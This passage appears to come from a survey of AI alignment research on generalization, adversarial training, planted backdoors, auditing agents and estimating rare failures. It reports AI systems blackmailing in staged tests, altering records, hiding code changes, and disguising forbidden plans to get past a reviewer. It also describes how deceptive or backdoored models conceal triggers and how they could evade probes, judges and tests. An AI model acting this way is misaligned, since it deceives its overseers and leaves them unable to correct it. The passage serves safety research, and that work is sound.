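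The last line of the table suggests that the rewriting step contributed more to the improvement than the choice of situation did. In this step, Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the advice examples lowered misbehavior only from 22% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better is more effective than only showing it the right action.

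A further experiment changed the coverage more cleanly. The researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning on harmful requests from users, then repeated the training with the same requests but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the request. Performance on the staged temptations improved slightly but noticeably faster with the varied version, which gives some support to Herd's suggestion to vary details that shouldn't matter.

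In the tests, the model faced the dilemma itself and could act, whereas in the advice examples it only advised people who faced one. But the dilemmas were similar, because in both cases someone could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. The model also could not gain real power in any of the tests. The experiments therefore show good behavior carrying over from conversation to fictional action, which is a much smaller change than going from fiction to a real opportunity to gain power.

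Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Good behavior on that test may not carry over to other situations, though. Training on staged temptations brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, yet in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than its successor, Opus 4.5. In a later study that simulated ordinary deployments, Anthropic describes AI agents altering records, hiding a change to code and mislabeling a transcript.

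Training on good examples can also hide bad behavior without removing it. One experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) started with a version of GPT-4.1 that earlier fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model gave no misaligned answers in the standard tests, but it still gave many when its instructions mentioned coding. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, and several coding-related prompts brought the behavior back.

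The researchers started from a model they knew to be misaligned, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training leaves some misalignment behind. It does show that a trained model can behave well in one context and badly in another, even though no one labeled examples of the switch and despite the bias toward simple rules.

### From small stakes to enormous ones

Some researchers have measured how a trained preference carries over to higher stakes. They want to make AI systems risk-averse, so that even a misaligned system would choose a modest, reliable payment over a small chance of seizing control. Developers can realistically train this preference only on small gambles, but it has to hold when the prize is enormous.

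The target is a formula that gives a sum of x dollars the value

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x).

A system that follows the utility function u(x) values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it would take a guaranteed $40 instead. Because u(x) never rises above zero, no prize is large enough to make up for a serious chance of losing. The system would give up a guaranteed $500 for a gamble between unlimited wealth and nothing only if the chance of winning were above 99.3%.

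Zhang and colleagues trained models to be risk-averse on small gambles, then tested them on astronomically large ones (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, 2026). The risk aversion partly carried over in several model families, but not consistently enough to serve as a failsafe.

Trained models also often failed to make the intended choice when the form of the question changed. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) repeated Zhang and colleagues' three training methods, which all used a menu of options with stated probabilities. They then tested the models on decisions that were embedded in a longer task, made through a software tool, described in words such as "likely", or left open-ended. On average, two Qwen models made the intended choice in only 46% to 57% of these cases. When there was no menu, some models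 answered in the format they had learned and put their whole budget into the gamble.

Dhoot and colleagues also trained models on open-ended situations from 16 areas of life, using a written description of a risk-averse character. The two Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of the altered cases, but these results come from the best of twelve versions. The older methods did as well or better on two Gemma models. The new method changed both the situations and the way of training, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from broader coverage.

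The money in all these tests was imaginary. Turning down a trillion dollars in a written question shows that a model applies its rule to large numbers, but not that it would turn down a real chance to take over.

Even without special training, AI models' attitudes to risk can change with the amount at stake. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a small gamble's average value to avoid the risk, but roughly 15% when the gamble was worth $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10 but would give up about 8% at high stakes. Two smaller models hardly changed. The larger models became more cautious, which is the safer direction, but a company that tested its assistant only with small sums would not have learned how it handles large ones.

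### How far the evidence reaches

Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, who both work on alignment at Anthropic and contributed to the experiments with advice, draw different lessons from this kind of evidence. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike writes that he was nervous in early 2025, when heavy reinforcement learning seemed to be producing models that lied and cheated, but that alignment then improved a lot within six months. For him, the most important lesson is that simple changes to training work very well. For example, the blackmail problem went away after his colleagues added some examples, prompts and data for the reward system.

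He also addresses the worry that models behave well only because they recognize the tests. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and the final model was less aware and less misaligned. His best guess is that awareness explains little of the improvement, though he can't say this for other companies' models.

In November 2025, Hubinger agreed that current models are mostly well aligned, but he argued that researchers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem. The misaligned models they caught wrote down their bad reasoning and fell for fake scenarios. Researchers can easily improve generalization when they can check how a model generalized. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide misalignment better, partly because they will be able to act as they imagine a real superintelligence would, instead of imitating crude science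 fiction villains.

He worries most about reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a business. These tasks reward gathering resources and influence, and could produce a model that has long-term goals of its own and fakes good behavior to protect them. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20% to 25%. He thought developers had done too little of this training for anyone to have seen the danger. None of the transfer experiments tests for this danger, because they start from models that developers trained in other ways.

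Leike accepts that alignment is still "on easy mode" while people can read and understand what models produce, and that nobody has solved it for superintelligence. He is more hopeful because he thinks people only need to align a model that is as good as they are at alignment research, and that model can then work on the harder problem. Researchers could check its work because it would be in their own field. He also expects this model to develop from current ones through many small improvements, so good behavior would only have to carry over from each model to a slightly better one.

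Hubinger supports the same plan but doubts that it avoids the difficulty, because making the automated researcher trustworthy may require solving some of the hard parts first. A reader of Leike's post raised the related concern that copies of one model would tend to share errors of judgment, so they would be worse at catching each other's errors than human scientists, who make different ones. Engineers found the same problem of shared errors when they had several programs vote.

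*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a position between the two. It argues that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the rising stakes. One critic replied that companies keep correcting the misbehavior they can see, so their models will come to look aligned whether or not they are.

Leike and Hubinger wrote before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack shows that serious failures still occur outside staged dilemmas, but it doesn't settle their disagreement, because investigators could reconstruct what the agents had done. To study failures that people would not notice, Hubinger wants researchers to train models on long tasks in ways that deliberately produce hidden misalignment. Because the researchers would know what was wrong with each model, they could check whether a proposed training method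 had fixed it.

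## Searching for failing inputs and training on them

Developers who doubt that a model's good behavior will carry over to new situations can search for inputs that make the model misbehave, then train it on them. This method is called adversarial training. An attacker, who may be a person or another AI model, proposes inputs, and a judge checks whether the model misbehaved on them. The developers retrain the model on the cases the judge confirms, and the attacker starts again on the new version.

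Searching for failures means developers don't have to wait for rare ones to turn up. If the office assistant pays a fraudster on one invoice in a billion, developers need billions of random tests to be fairly sure of seeing it happen. An attacker who suspects that the assistant accepts letters about new bank details too readily might find the failure in an afternoon.

A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. If a million random tests produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate for similar invoices. No such formula applies when attackers choose the inputs, because they may have missed the ones that cause failures.

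### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016, Christiano described a setting in which this approach could in principle keep a system from causing any disaster at all. He called it "learning with catastrophes", where a catastrophe is an event so bad that people won't accept even one. The system works through a series of episodes, such as days at the office. Each episode produces a transcript of what the system observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. If a real episode ever contains a catastrophe, the system has failed. Otherwise, it should earn about as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

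The main assumption is that during training a judge can tell whether any transcript is catastrophic, even one of events that never happened. The assistant's developers can invent an email, record what the assistant does with it, and show the record to an accountant before the assistant handles real money. Once the assistant is in use, there is no time to ask the accountant about every payment.

Christiano wanted the judge to flag a transcript only if the system made a terrible decision in response to plausible observations. One reader pointed out that if the judge looked only at outcomes, no assistant could count as safe, because the company's bank might collapse whatever the assistant does.

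With unlimited computing power, the developers could run the system in every possible environment, add each catastrophe to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until none remained. The process would end because a competent learner needs only a limited number of corrections. This exhaustive search would make all the system's mistakes happen on made-up invoices rather than in real use, where they could come at the worst possible moment.

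Searching every input is impossible in practice, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of 100 words. Christiano therefore suggested training a second AI system, the adversary, to play the part of the environment. The adversary earns +1 if it produces a catastrophe and −1 if it doesn't. Once it has failed a set number of times in a row, the main system handles a real episode. The hope is that if a good adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real world can't either.

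Christiano warned that this method had serious problems and would not work by itself. An adversary can't construct some inputs, such as an email containing the factors of RSA-2048. The judge may also fail, since a powerful system could take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person. He thought the judge should be a team of people and AI systems that together were more competent than the system in training.

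### Redwood Research's injury filter

Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a small scale in a project that Christiano had proposed. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model that read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. The researchers counted the new sentence as a catastrophe if it introduced an injury to any character. People can usually recognize an injury in a story, but nobody can write a formula for one, and the same is true of many real catastrophes.

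Ziegler and colleagues left the story model unchanged and trained a second model as a filter, which scored each proposed sentence for how likely it was to contain an injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another. A lower threshold catches more injuries but also discards more harmless sentences, which could make the stories worse. At a threshold of about 0.2%, the filter rejected around a quarter of harmless sentences, but readers liked the filtered stories almost exactly as much as the unfiltered ones.

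The filter went through three rounds of attack and retraining. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries by hand that the filter would miss. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased their successful examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

Before this training, contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure with the tool and 20 minutes without it. Afterwards they took 26 and 44 minutes, about twice as long, but they could still fool the filter.

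Adversarial training produced no measurable gain on ordinary stories. Among about 100,000 new sentences, 2,447 contained injuries, and the filter missed two of these both before and after the training. With so few misses, the test could hardly have detected an improvement.

In his interview with Filan, Ziegler loosely matched these measurements to two strategies a deceptive system might use. The time needed to find a failure is relevant to a system that waits for a clear sign that it is in real use, and the rate of misses on ordinary stories is relevant to one that misbehaves at random but very rarely. Filan suggested that a system might also steer the world into a situation that training never covered and misbehave only there. Ziegler answered that steering the world for this purpose would already be unacceptable, so the judge should catch the steering itself.

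### Why the filter stayed fragile

A few months later Ziegler, posting as dmz (2022), was more negative in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had hoped to build a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, but fell well short. He regretted that Redwood's original announcement was too positive. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague wrote a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, low enough to let it through.

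One reason was that the contractors had mostly written borderline cases, such as a remark hinting that someone's throat had been slit the day before. They had been told to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they had no incentive to write blatant cases. The filter therefore got little training on the worst failures.

dmz also suspected that the filter had partly learned to recognize the style of the attacks. An office assistant could make the same mistake by learning to distrust emails that sound like the company's security testers, while still believing real fraudsters. More frequent retraining might have helped, because the attackers would then have had to write examples that looked like ordinary stories. He expected this problem to persist with much more advanced AI. If the attacks are too weak to fool a model, it may learn to resist only those attacks.

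The filter was also a small model that often failed because it misunderstood the story, a kind of failure Christiano calls benign. After reading about the exploding eyes, the researcher Quintin Pope gave the passage to GPT-3, which reliably recognized the violence when he asked it to reason step by step. A member of the Redwood team replied that this was unsurprising because the attack targeted a different model, and that the important question was how hard it would be to find a new attack on GPT-3.

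Greater ability does not guarantee resistance to attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an opponent that beat a superhuman Go program in 97% of games. Training this opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train the Go program. As of 2023, FAR.AI knew of no machine learning system doing a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack.

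If the judge is an AI model, it has this problem too. Training that rewards the assistant for whatever the judge accepts also rewards it for finding the judge's mistakes.

### Training against a planted trigger

Redwood's researchers didn't know in advance which failures their filter had, but in the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, Hubinger and colleagues planted the failure by training language models to behave deceptively only when a particular trigger was present. They then tried to remove this behavior with three standard methods: training on human ratings, fine-tuning on good examples, and adversarial training. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), the behavior survived, and adversarial training taught the models to conceal it better.

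Adversarial training could have this effect on an assistant that steals whenever a letter carries one bank's letterhead. Suppose the attackers don't know about this trigger but find that similar letterheads sometimes set off a theft too, and the developers train the assistant not to steal in those cases. The assistant could learn never to steal, or it could learn to check the letterhead more carefully, since both rules fit the new examples. If it learns the second rule, similar letterheads stop setting off thefts and the attackers find nothing, but the original letterhead still sets one off.

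*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* concludes that deception nobody planted would be considerably harder to remove, since researchers would not know it was there. The experiments don't establish this, because Hubinger and colleagues trained the behavior in deliberately, which may have fixed it more firmly than any deception that ordinary training produces by accident. *BEEAR* (2024) also reports weakening some planted triggers by searching the model's numerical representations of text instead of searching for actual sentences.

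### Triggers that nobody planted

Ordinary training data can also create triggers. In another experiment from *Conditional misalignment*, which showed that misbehavior can survive training on good examples, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions on other subjects, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

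In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure computer code and helpful, honest conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was told to format its answers as a line of code, the rate was 25%.

To prevent this kind of spread, developers add an instruction to the bad examples that makes the bad behavior look requested, so that the model has less reason to adopt it in general. A further experiment applied this method to data that had taught GPT-4.1 to claim to be Adolf Hitler, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never made the claim without an instruction, but nearly always did with this one. Some also made it when instructed never to adopt an unexpected character, so the trigger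 was apparently the instruction's wording rather than its meaning.

These models were artificial, and the amounts of data were small. *Conditional misalignment* also cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a model trained on human ratings still misbehaved in some contexts.

Attackers are more likely to find accidental triggers than ones a saboteur has hidden. Accidental triggers are ordinary features of text and resemble whatever was wrong with the training data, so developers can search the data for suspicious examples and build tests around them. A deceptive model that chose its own condition for misbehaving would leave no such examples.

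### AI models as attackers

In 2022, Redwood relied on people to search for failing inputs because it couldn't train a language model to do it. AI models now do much of this work, and *ANCHOR* (2026) describes several such tools. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested it with auditing agents that look for deception and hidden goals. In Petri, an auditor model invents a scenario, simulates the user and the tools, and talks with the tested model over many turns. Another tool, Bloom, examines one kind of misbehavior in depth. Anthropic has also developed a method that searches for whole categories of user requests that lead a model to act out of character, so developers don't have to find them one request at a time.

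A weak attacker makes a model look safer than it is. *ANCHOR* warns that existing auditors underestimate the risk because they either refuse to play malicious users with catastrophic aims or fail to get the harmful result when they do.

To measure how good AI auditors are, researchers need models whose faults they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, each a Llama model trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and then trained not to confess it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. Adding the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

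One of the hidden behaviors had a trigger, which was that the user worked at Anthropic. The model gave these users only positive feedback and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by talking to the model. On versions with the milder training against confession, it succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts when it could make the model write the user's messages instead of the replies. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a clue to the trigger.

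A model's training strongly affected how hard it was to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some models their behavior through documents describing it, and others through example conversations. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group, which learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. For the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. As in *Sleeper Agents*, training a model on attempts to expose its behavior could make that behavior harder to detect.

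More information could also make the investigator perform worse. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when it received summaries from Petri, partly because it spent its time following up possible signs of dramatic misbehavior that Petri had flagged, such as self-preservation.

Sheshadri and colleagues note that the test may be too easy, because adding one narrow behavior to a finished model tends to leave clear traces.

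### Automated repair of ten known failures

AI models can also search for ways to fix the failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to do this. The work came from an Anthropic fellowship program and covered ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and following malicious instructions hidden in documents.

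For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes and received a score on three to five benchmarks. It then tried to improve the score, and could see the other agents' results. The agents never saw the test questions or the additional benchmark that Chen and colleagues held back. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

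The best-scoring method improved scores on the held-back benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, to Petri's invented conversations. They depended on using a variety of benchmarks, since agents that worked on only one didn't find methods that generalized.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 human researchers for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on each. Anthropic reports that on deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20%. The comparison favors the automated researchers, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The check on general abilities was also loose. For five of the failures,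 the winning method lowered the model's instruction-following score by about 10 to 12 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

A monitor confirmed that agents had cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, the agent had retrained the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but a few agents disguised forbidden plans to get them past the reviewer.

A smaller experiment came closer to adversarial training of a leading model. Claude Sonnet 5 created training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and Petri searched each retrained version for misbehavior. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on Petri's alignment measure. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing this measure, so the comparison is weaker evidence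 of how the two versions would behave elsewhere.

### From known failures to unknown ones

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't work on failures that are unknown or too rare to have a benchmark, because there is no score to improve. They did not test whether the fixes last through extensive further training on other tasks. Another version of their paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

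*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers automated researchers working on problems where no score reliably measures success. Even if the researchers are honest, their work may contain systematic errors that neither they nor humans notice. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe model. This is worse than finding no solution, because developers who know they have failed can withhold the model.

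Before releasing the Claude models that later broke into real organizations during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic audited them and found no sign of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behavior, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that a model cannot solve without going outside its limits. Anthropic could write these tests because the failure had already happened and people had survived it.

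Comparing two independent searches can show roughly how many failures both missed. Suppose two teams attack the assistant separately. One finds 40 kinds of failure, the other finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so it probably found about half of all the failures, which suggests a total of around 100. The teams found 70 between them, so about 30 remain. This estimate is too low if some failures are harder to find than others, and it leaves out any that neither team could have produced.

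If a model behaves well on the inputs that attackers can produce, that is some evidence that it will behave well on those they can't. dmz argues that the worst catastrophes require skilled actions, such as hacking a data center and feeding its operators false information. A model won't do this by accident, and with the right incentives it should easily refrain. If training on many different staged thefts teaches the assistant not to steal, it may also refrain from thefts that nobody can stage.

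The evidence is weaker if training might instead have taught the assistant to be more selective about when it steals. Suppose the developers consider 100 equally likely ways the assistant could have turned out. In 90 it is honest, in eight it would steal under conditions that attackers can produce, and in two it would steal only under conditions they can't, such as a real chance to get away with it. If adversarial training makes the assistant honest in all eight cases, the chance that it is dishonest falls from 10% to 2%. If training makes it honest in only four of them and teaches it in the other four to wait for a condition that attackers can't produce, the chance falls only to 6%. The attackers find nothing more in either case, so the developers can't learn which figure is right by searching further.

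## Checking a model without producing the failing input

Adversarial training works only when an attacker can write down an input that makes the model fail. Other methods instead use a description of that input, the model's internal activity, or calculations from its weights.

### Penalizing a description

In relaxed adversarial training, the attacker describes a kind of situation instead of producing an example of it. "An email that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a valid description, or pseudo-input, although nobody can write the email. In Christiano's original version, a judge decides whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation, and training penalizes the model if so. He excluded descriptions such as "whatever would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could be safe on all of them.

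Hubinger replaces the judge's yes or no with a probability in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The penalty for a description α is

P(α) × P(unacceptable behavior | α).

The first factor is the chance that an input in real use fits the description, and the second is the chance that the model behaves unacceptably on such an input. The attacker looks for the description with the largest product of the two.

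Suppose the office assistant's developers expect one email in 10 million to contain the factors of RSA-2048. After studying the assistant's internals, they are 90% sure that it steals when it sees them. The penalty is the product of these two probabilities, 9 in 100 million, or an expected 90 thefts over a billion emails. Training can now push the assistant to stop stealing in response to the factors, without anyone having to factor RSA-2048.

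Using probabilities also helps with conditions that may be impossible, such as the assistant receiving a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The developers only have to estimate how likely it is that a proof exists and reaches the assistant, without showing that one exists.

The product never exceeds the total probability of unacceptable behavior, and it equals that total if the description covers every failing input, as "an email that makes the assistant steal" always does. Hubinger's version can allow that description, but the description doesn't help, because estimating how often such emails arrive is the original problem.

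Hubinger has the estimate made by a person who can consult the model, a combination he calls an amplified model. This estimator can't check the second factor by sampling emails that contain the factors. But a condition the model can't detect shouldn't affect its behavior, so the estimator needs to consider only conditions the model can detect. Someone with access to all of the model's knowledge has a reasonable chance of identifying those.

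### What could go wrong with the estimates

A dishonest assistant may lie when asked about its own behavior. Hubinger proposes consulting an older version that the developers already trust. Suppose the older version can reliably oversee models up to 100 training steps ahead of it. The developers then check the model before the hundredth step. If they find bad behavior, they search the saved versions for the point where it first appeared and retrain from just before it.

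Even an honest estimator must give low estimates only when the risk is low, which requires a good picture of the inputs the model will receive in use. This could backfire, because a model that shares the picture can better choose when to misbehave. Every dangerous model must also have some description that would convince the estimator of the danger, and the attacker must be able to find it.

Hubinger considers the last condition the most critical. Developers must be able to find a good model that the estimator can confidently approve. An estimator who is suspicious by default will reject most dangerous models, but also any good model whose workings are unclear. Suppose the estimator can never be more than 99% sure that the assistant would not steal on seeing the factors. The estimated risk then cannot fall below one in a billion per email. Over a billion emails, that adds up to an estimate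 of at least one expected theft from a single description, even if the assistant is perfectly honest.

Some models would be hard to judge even with good tools. A model may be honest now but turn deceptive if it has more time to think or learns more about its situation, so the estimator must also judge what the model could become. Another model might run a learning process of its own and produce a second system with different goals. A third might learn to predict which thefts the estimator would miss and choose those.

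One critic worried that penalizing visible misbehavior would teach a model to hide it. Hubinger replied that the penalty only needs to work before the model becomes deceptive. He hoped to use that time to instill a property that is easy to verify and rules out deception, such as caring only about the present task.

He concludes that almost everything depends on transparency, the ability to see how a model reaches its decisions. Developers would need to know what the model would do in situations they can't create, and current tools don't show this.

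### Looking for the machinery of a failure

Christiano argues that a malign failure must draw on abilities the model uses in training, because a part of the network that never does anything in training can't become intelligent. An inspector can therefore look for the parts such a failure would use while the assistant processes ordinary invoices, without imagining every input it might meet.

He illustrated this with aliens who try to produce mathematicians by simulating human evolution. They take some humans out of the simulation and give them alien problems, which the humans always solve faithfully. If the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might discover that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would escape if they could.

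The argument is much weaker for benign failures, because a failure such as misreading a Portuguese invoice requires no intelligence. One reader thought the argument assumed that models perform badly outside their training distribution. Christiano answered that it doesn't. Capable parts of a model may work very well on new inputs, but they must have done something in training to become capable.

A more serious difficulty is that the machinery a model would use to cause harm can also have an innocent use. An assistant that can schedule a month of payments can also plan a theft, so an inspector who finds its planning ability learns little about when it would steal. Finding a check for the factors of RSA-2048 would tell the inspector more, because bookkeeping doesn't need one. But Kokotajlo's example of an honest system that changes its goals after long debate contains no such check, and there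 is no plan to find during training.

Acting on what inspectors find can also make later failures harder to see, because developers who repeatedly train away the failures they recognize may be left with ones they don't understand. Christiano advised developers who are at all unsure of their methods to treat even one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training it away and carrying on.

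Christiano also considered verification, which aims to prove mathematically that no input leads to an unacceptable failure. Proofs about large networks are extremely hard, and nobody can define a catastrophe formally. To get around the missing definition, he suggested building a slow, trusted model of human judgment and proving that the fast assistant never does anything the slow model would reject. A critic expected such a proof to take far more computation than training the assistant. Christiano thought the extra computation might be acceptable if the property was easy to satisfy with a wide margin.

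### Probes and changes to internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tried probes on the *Sleeper Agents* models, which misbehave when they see a planted trigger. They recorded a model's activity as it processed a "yes" and a "no" to general questions, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and built the probe from the difference. The probe predicted when the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, although they had used no examples of the trigger to build it.

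The same kind of probe could monitor the office assistant and give a signal when an email with the factors arrives, so developers wouldn't need the factors in advance. But the *Sleeper Agents* models had been trained to make one sharp switch in behavior, which may have made the signal unusually easy to detect. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe useless. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, a classifier's accuracy at detecting a cue fell to chance while the model still used the cue.

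Developers can also alter a model's internal activity during training. In latent adversarial training, an attacker changes numbers inside the network instead of words in the input, and the network learns to behave well despite the changes. If the assistant has an internal signal for "the factors are here", the attacker can switch it on without knowing the factors. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) notes that this can work even when failing inputs are hard to find. *BEEAR* used the same idea in its search, which weakened some planted triggers.

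The difficulty is deciding how much the attacker may change. Christiano wanted attackers to be able to cause any failure that could arise naturally, but an attacker with too much control can make even a safe model fail. For example, an attacker who can set the network's final layer can make it output "pay the fraudster".

### Calculating the chance of a disaster

Another approach is to estimate the probability of a disaster without looking for an input that causes one. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a hypothetical detector, itself a neural network, that outputs 1 if an action is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Attaching the detector to the model gives one larger network, and the task is to estimate how often this network outputs 1 over a chosen distribution of inputs.

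Suppose the detector flags a payment only if 20 warning signs are all present, and each sign is present in 1% of cases. If the signs are independent, the probability of a flag is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling cannot practically measure a probability this small. If something inside the assistant makes all 20 signs appear together, the true probability is far higher, and the method should find this common cause.

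The estimate doesn't have to be precise to expose deception. Even a deceptive model that is extremely good at recognizing tests will occasionally make a mistake and act on its real goals. An honest model would almost never cause a catastrophe by accident, because doing so takes so many skilled steps. So its probability of causing one should be much lower than the deceptive model's, even if both are tiny.

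The simplest version of the method works through the network layer by layer, keeping only the averages and correlations of the internal activity. This loses too much information. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no fact about an invoice, and the next computes the same fact again and checks that the answers match. They always match, but because the method doesn't keep track of how the first answer was computed, it treats the two as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

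Calculating such probabilities accurately is infeasible in general. The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate them well enough by using all the information that went into training the model. Suppose the assistant steals whenever an email solves a certain logic puzzle with 100 conditions, each of which a random answer meets with probability 7/8. If the conditions are random, a sensible estimate of the probability of theft is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. If training selected a puzzle that is easy to solve, this estimate could be far too low, but a method that followed the training process would have the information to correct it.

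The detector is another weak point. It could be an older, trusted AI model with extra time to examine each action. If the detector cannot recognize some catastrophic actions, and the assistant can identify which ones, the estimated risk will stay low no matter how good the mathematics is.

Even a perfect estimate covers only the chosen distribution of inputs. Developers can widen the distribution, for instance by adding random noise to ordinary emails. A distribution over all possible texts includes the factors of RSA-2048, but with a probability below one in 10³⁰⁰, regardless of how likely they are to appear in real use. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a deceptive model could wait for an input that it predicts but testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. To catch this, the estimate would have to include any information the model has about its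 future inputs.

### Tests on rare words

Wu and Hilton tested several methods for estimating how often a small language model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word) when given random text of a certain kind. The models had one, two or four layers. The researchers first ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually miss the token.

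Two of the methods used importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Suppose one email in a million mentions both a new bank and a deadline, and the assistant steals on 30% of these. Testers can draw emails from an altered distribution in which one in 10 has both features, so about 3% of their draws will lead to a theft. Such emails are 100,000 times as common in the altered distribution, so the testers divide the 3% by 100,000 and get the correct rate, 3 in 10 million.

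The other two methods, called activation extrapolation, do not need an example of the event. The better one records the model's internal activity just before the model chooses a word, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial cases, and the method counts how many would produce the word in question.

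Importance sampling was more accurate than the better extrapolation method, which still beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling works only if a search can find inputs that produce the word. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function with 256 random-looking output bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but that output's probability is easy to estimate as one in 2²⁵⁶.

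These methods could also be used in training, by adjusting the model to lower the estimate. Training with importance sampling amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because it finds failing inputs and trains the model on them. Extrapolation could reduce failures that no search has found, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in it despite its weaker results.

The artificial cases are reliable only if the two parts are independent, and parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this can bias the estimates when a model's internal activity does not follow bell curves. The experiments also covered only single words, whereas a theft takes many steps. The words in their inputs were independent of each other, unlike the words in a real email.

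### Forecasting large-scale use from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to try to predict failures in up to hundreds of thousands. They measured the probability that each query would produce a bad answer, instead of recording only whether it did. The probabilities for the riskiest queries follow a pattern that a developer can extrapolate to larger numbers of queries.

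Let Q(n) be the probability of failure that one query in n meets or exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n, −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. It forecasts by fitting this curve to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

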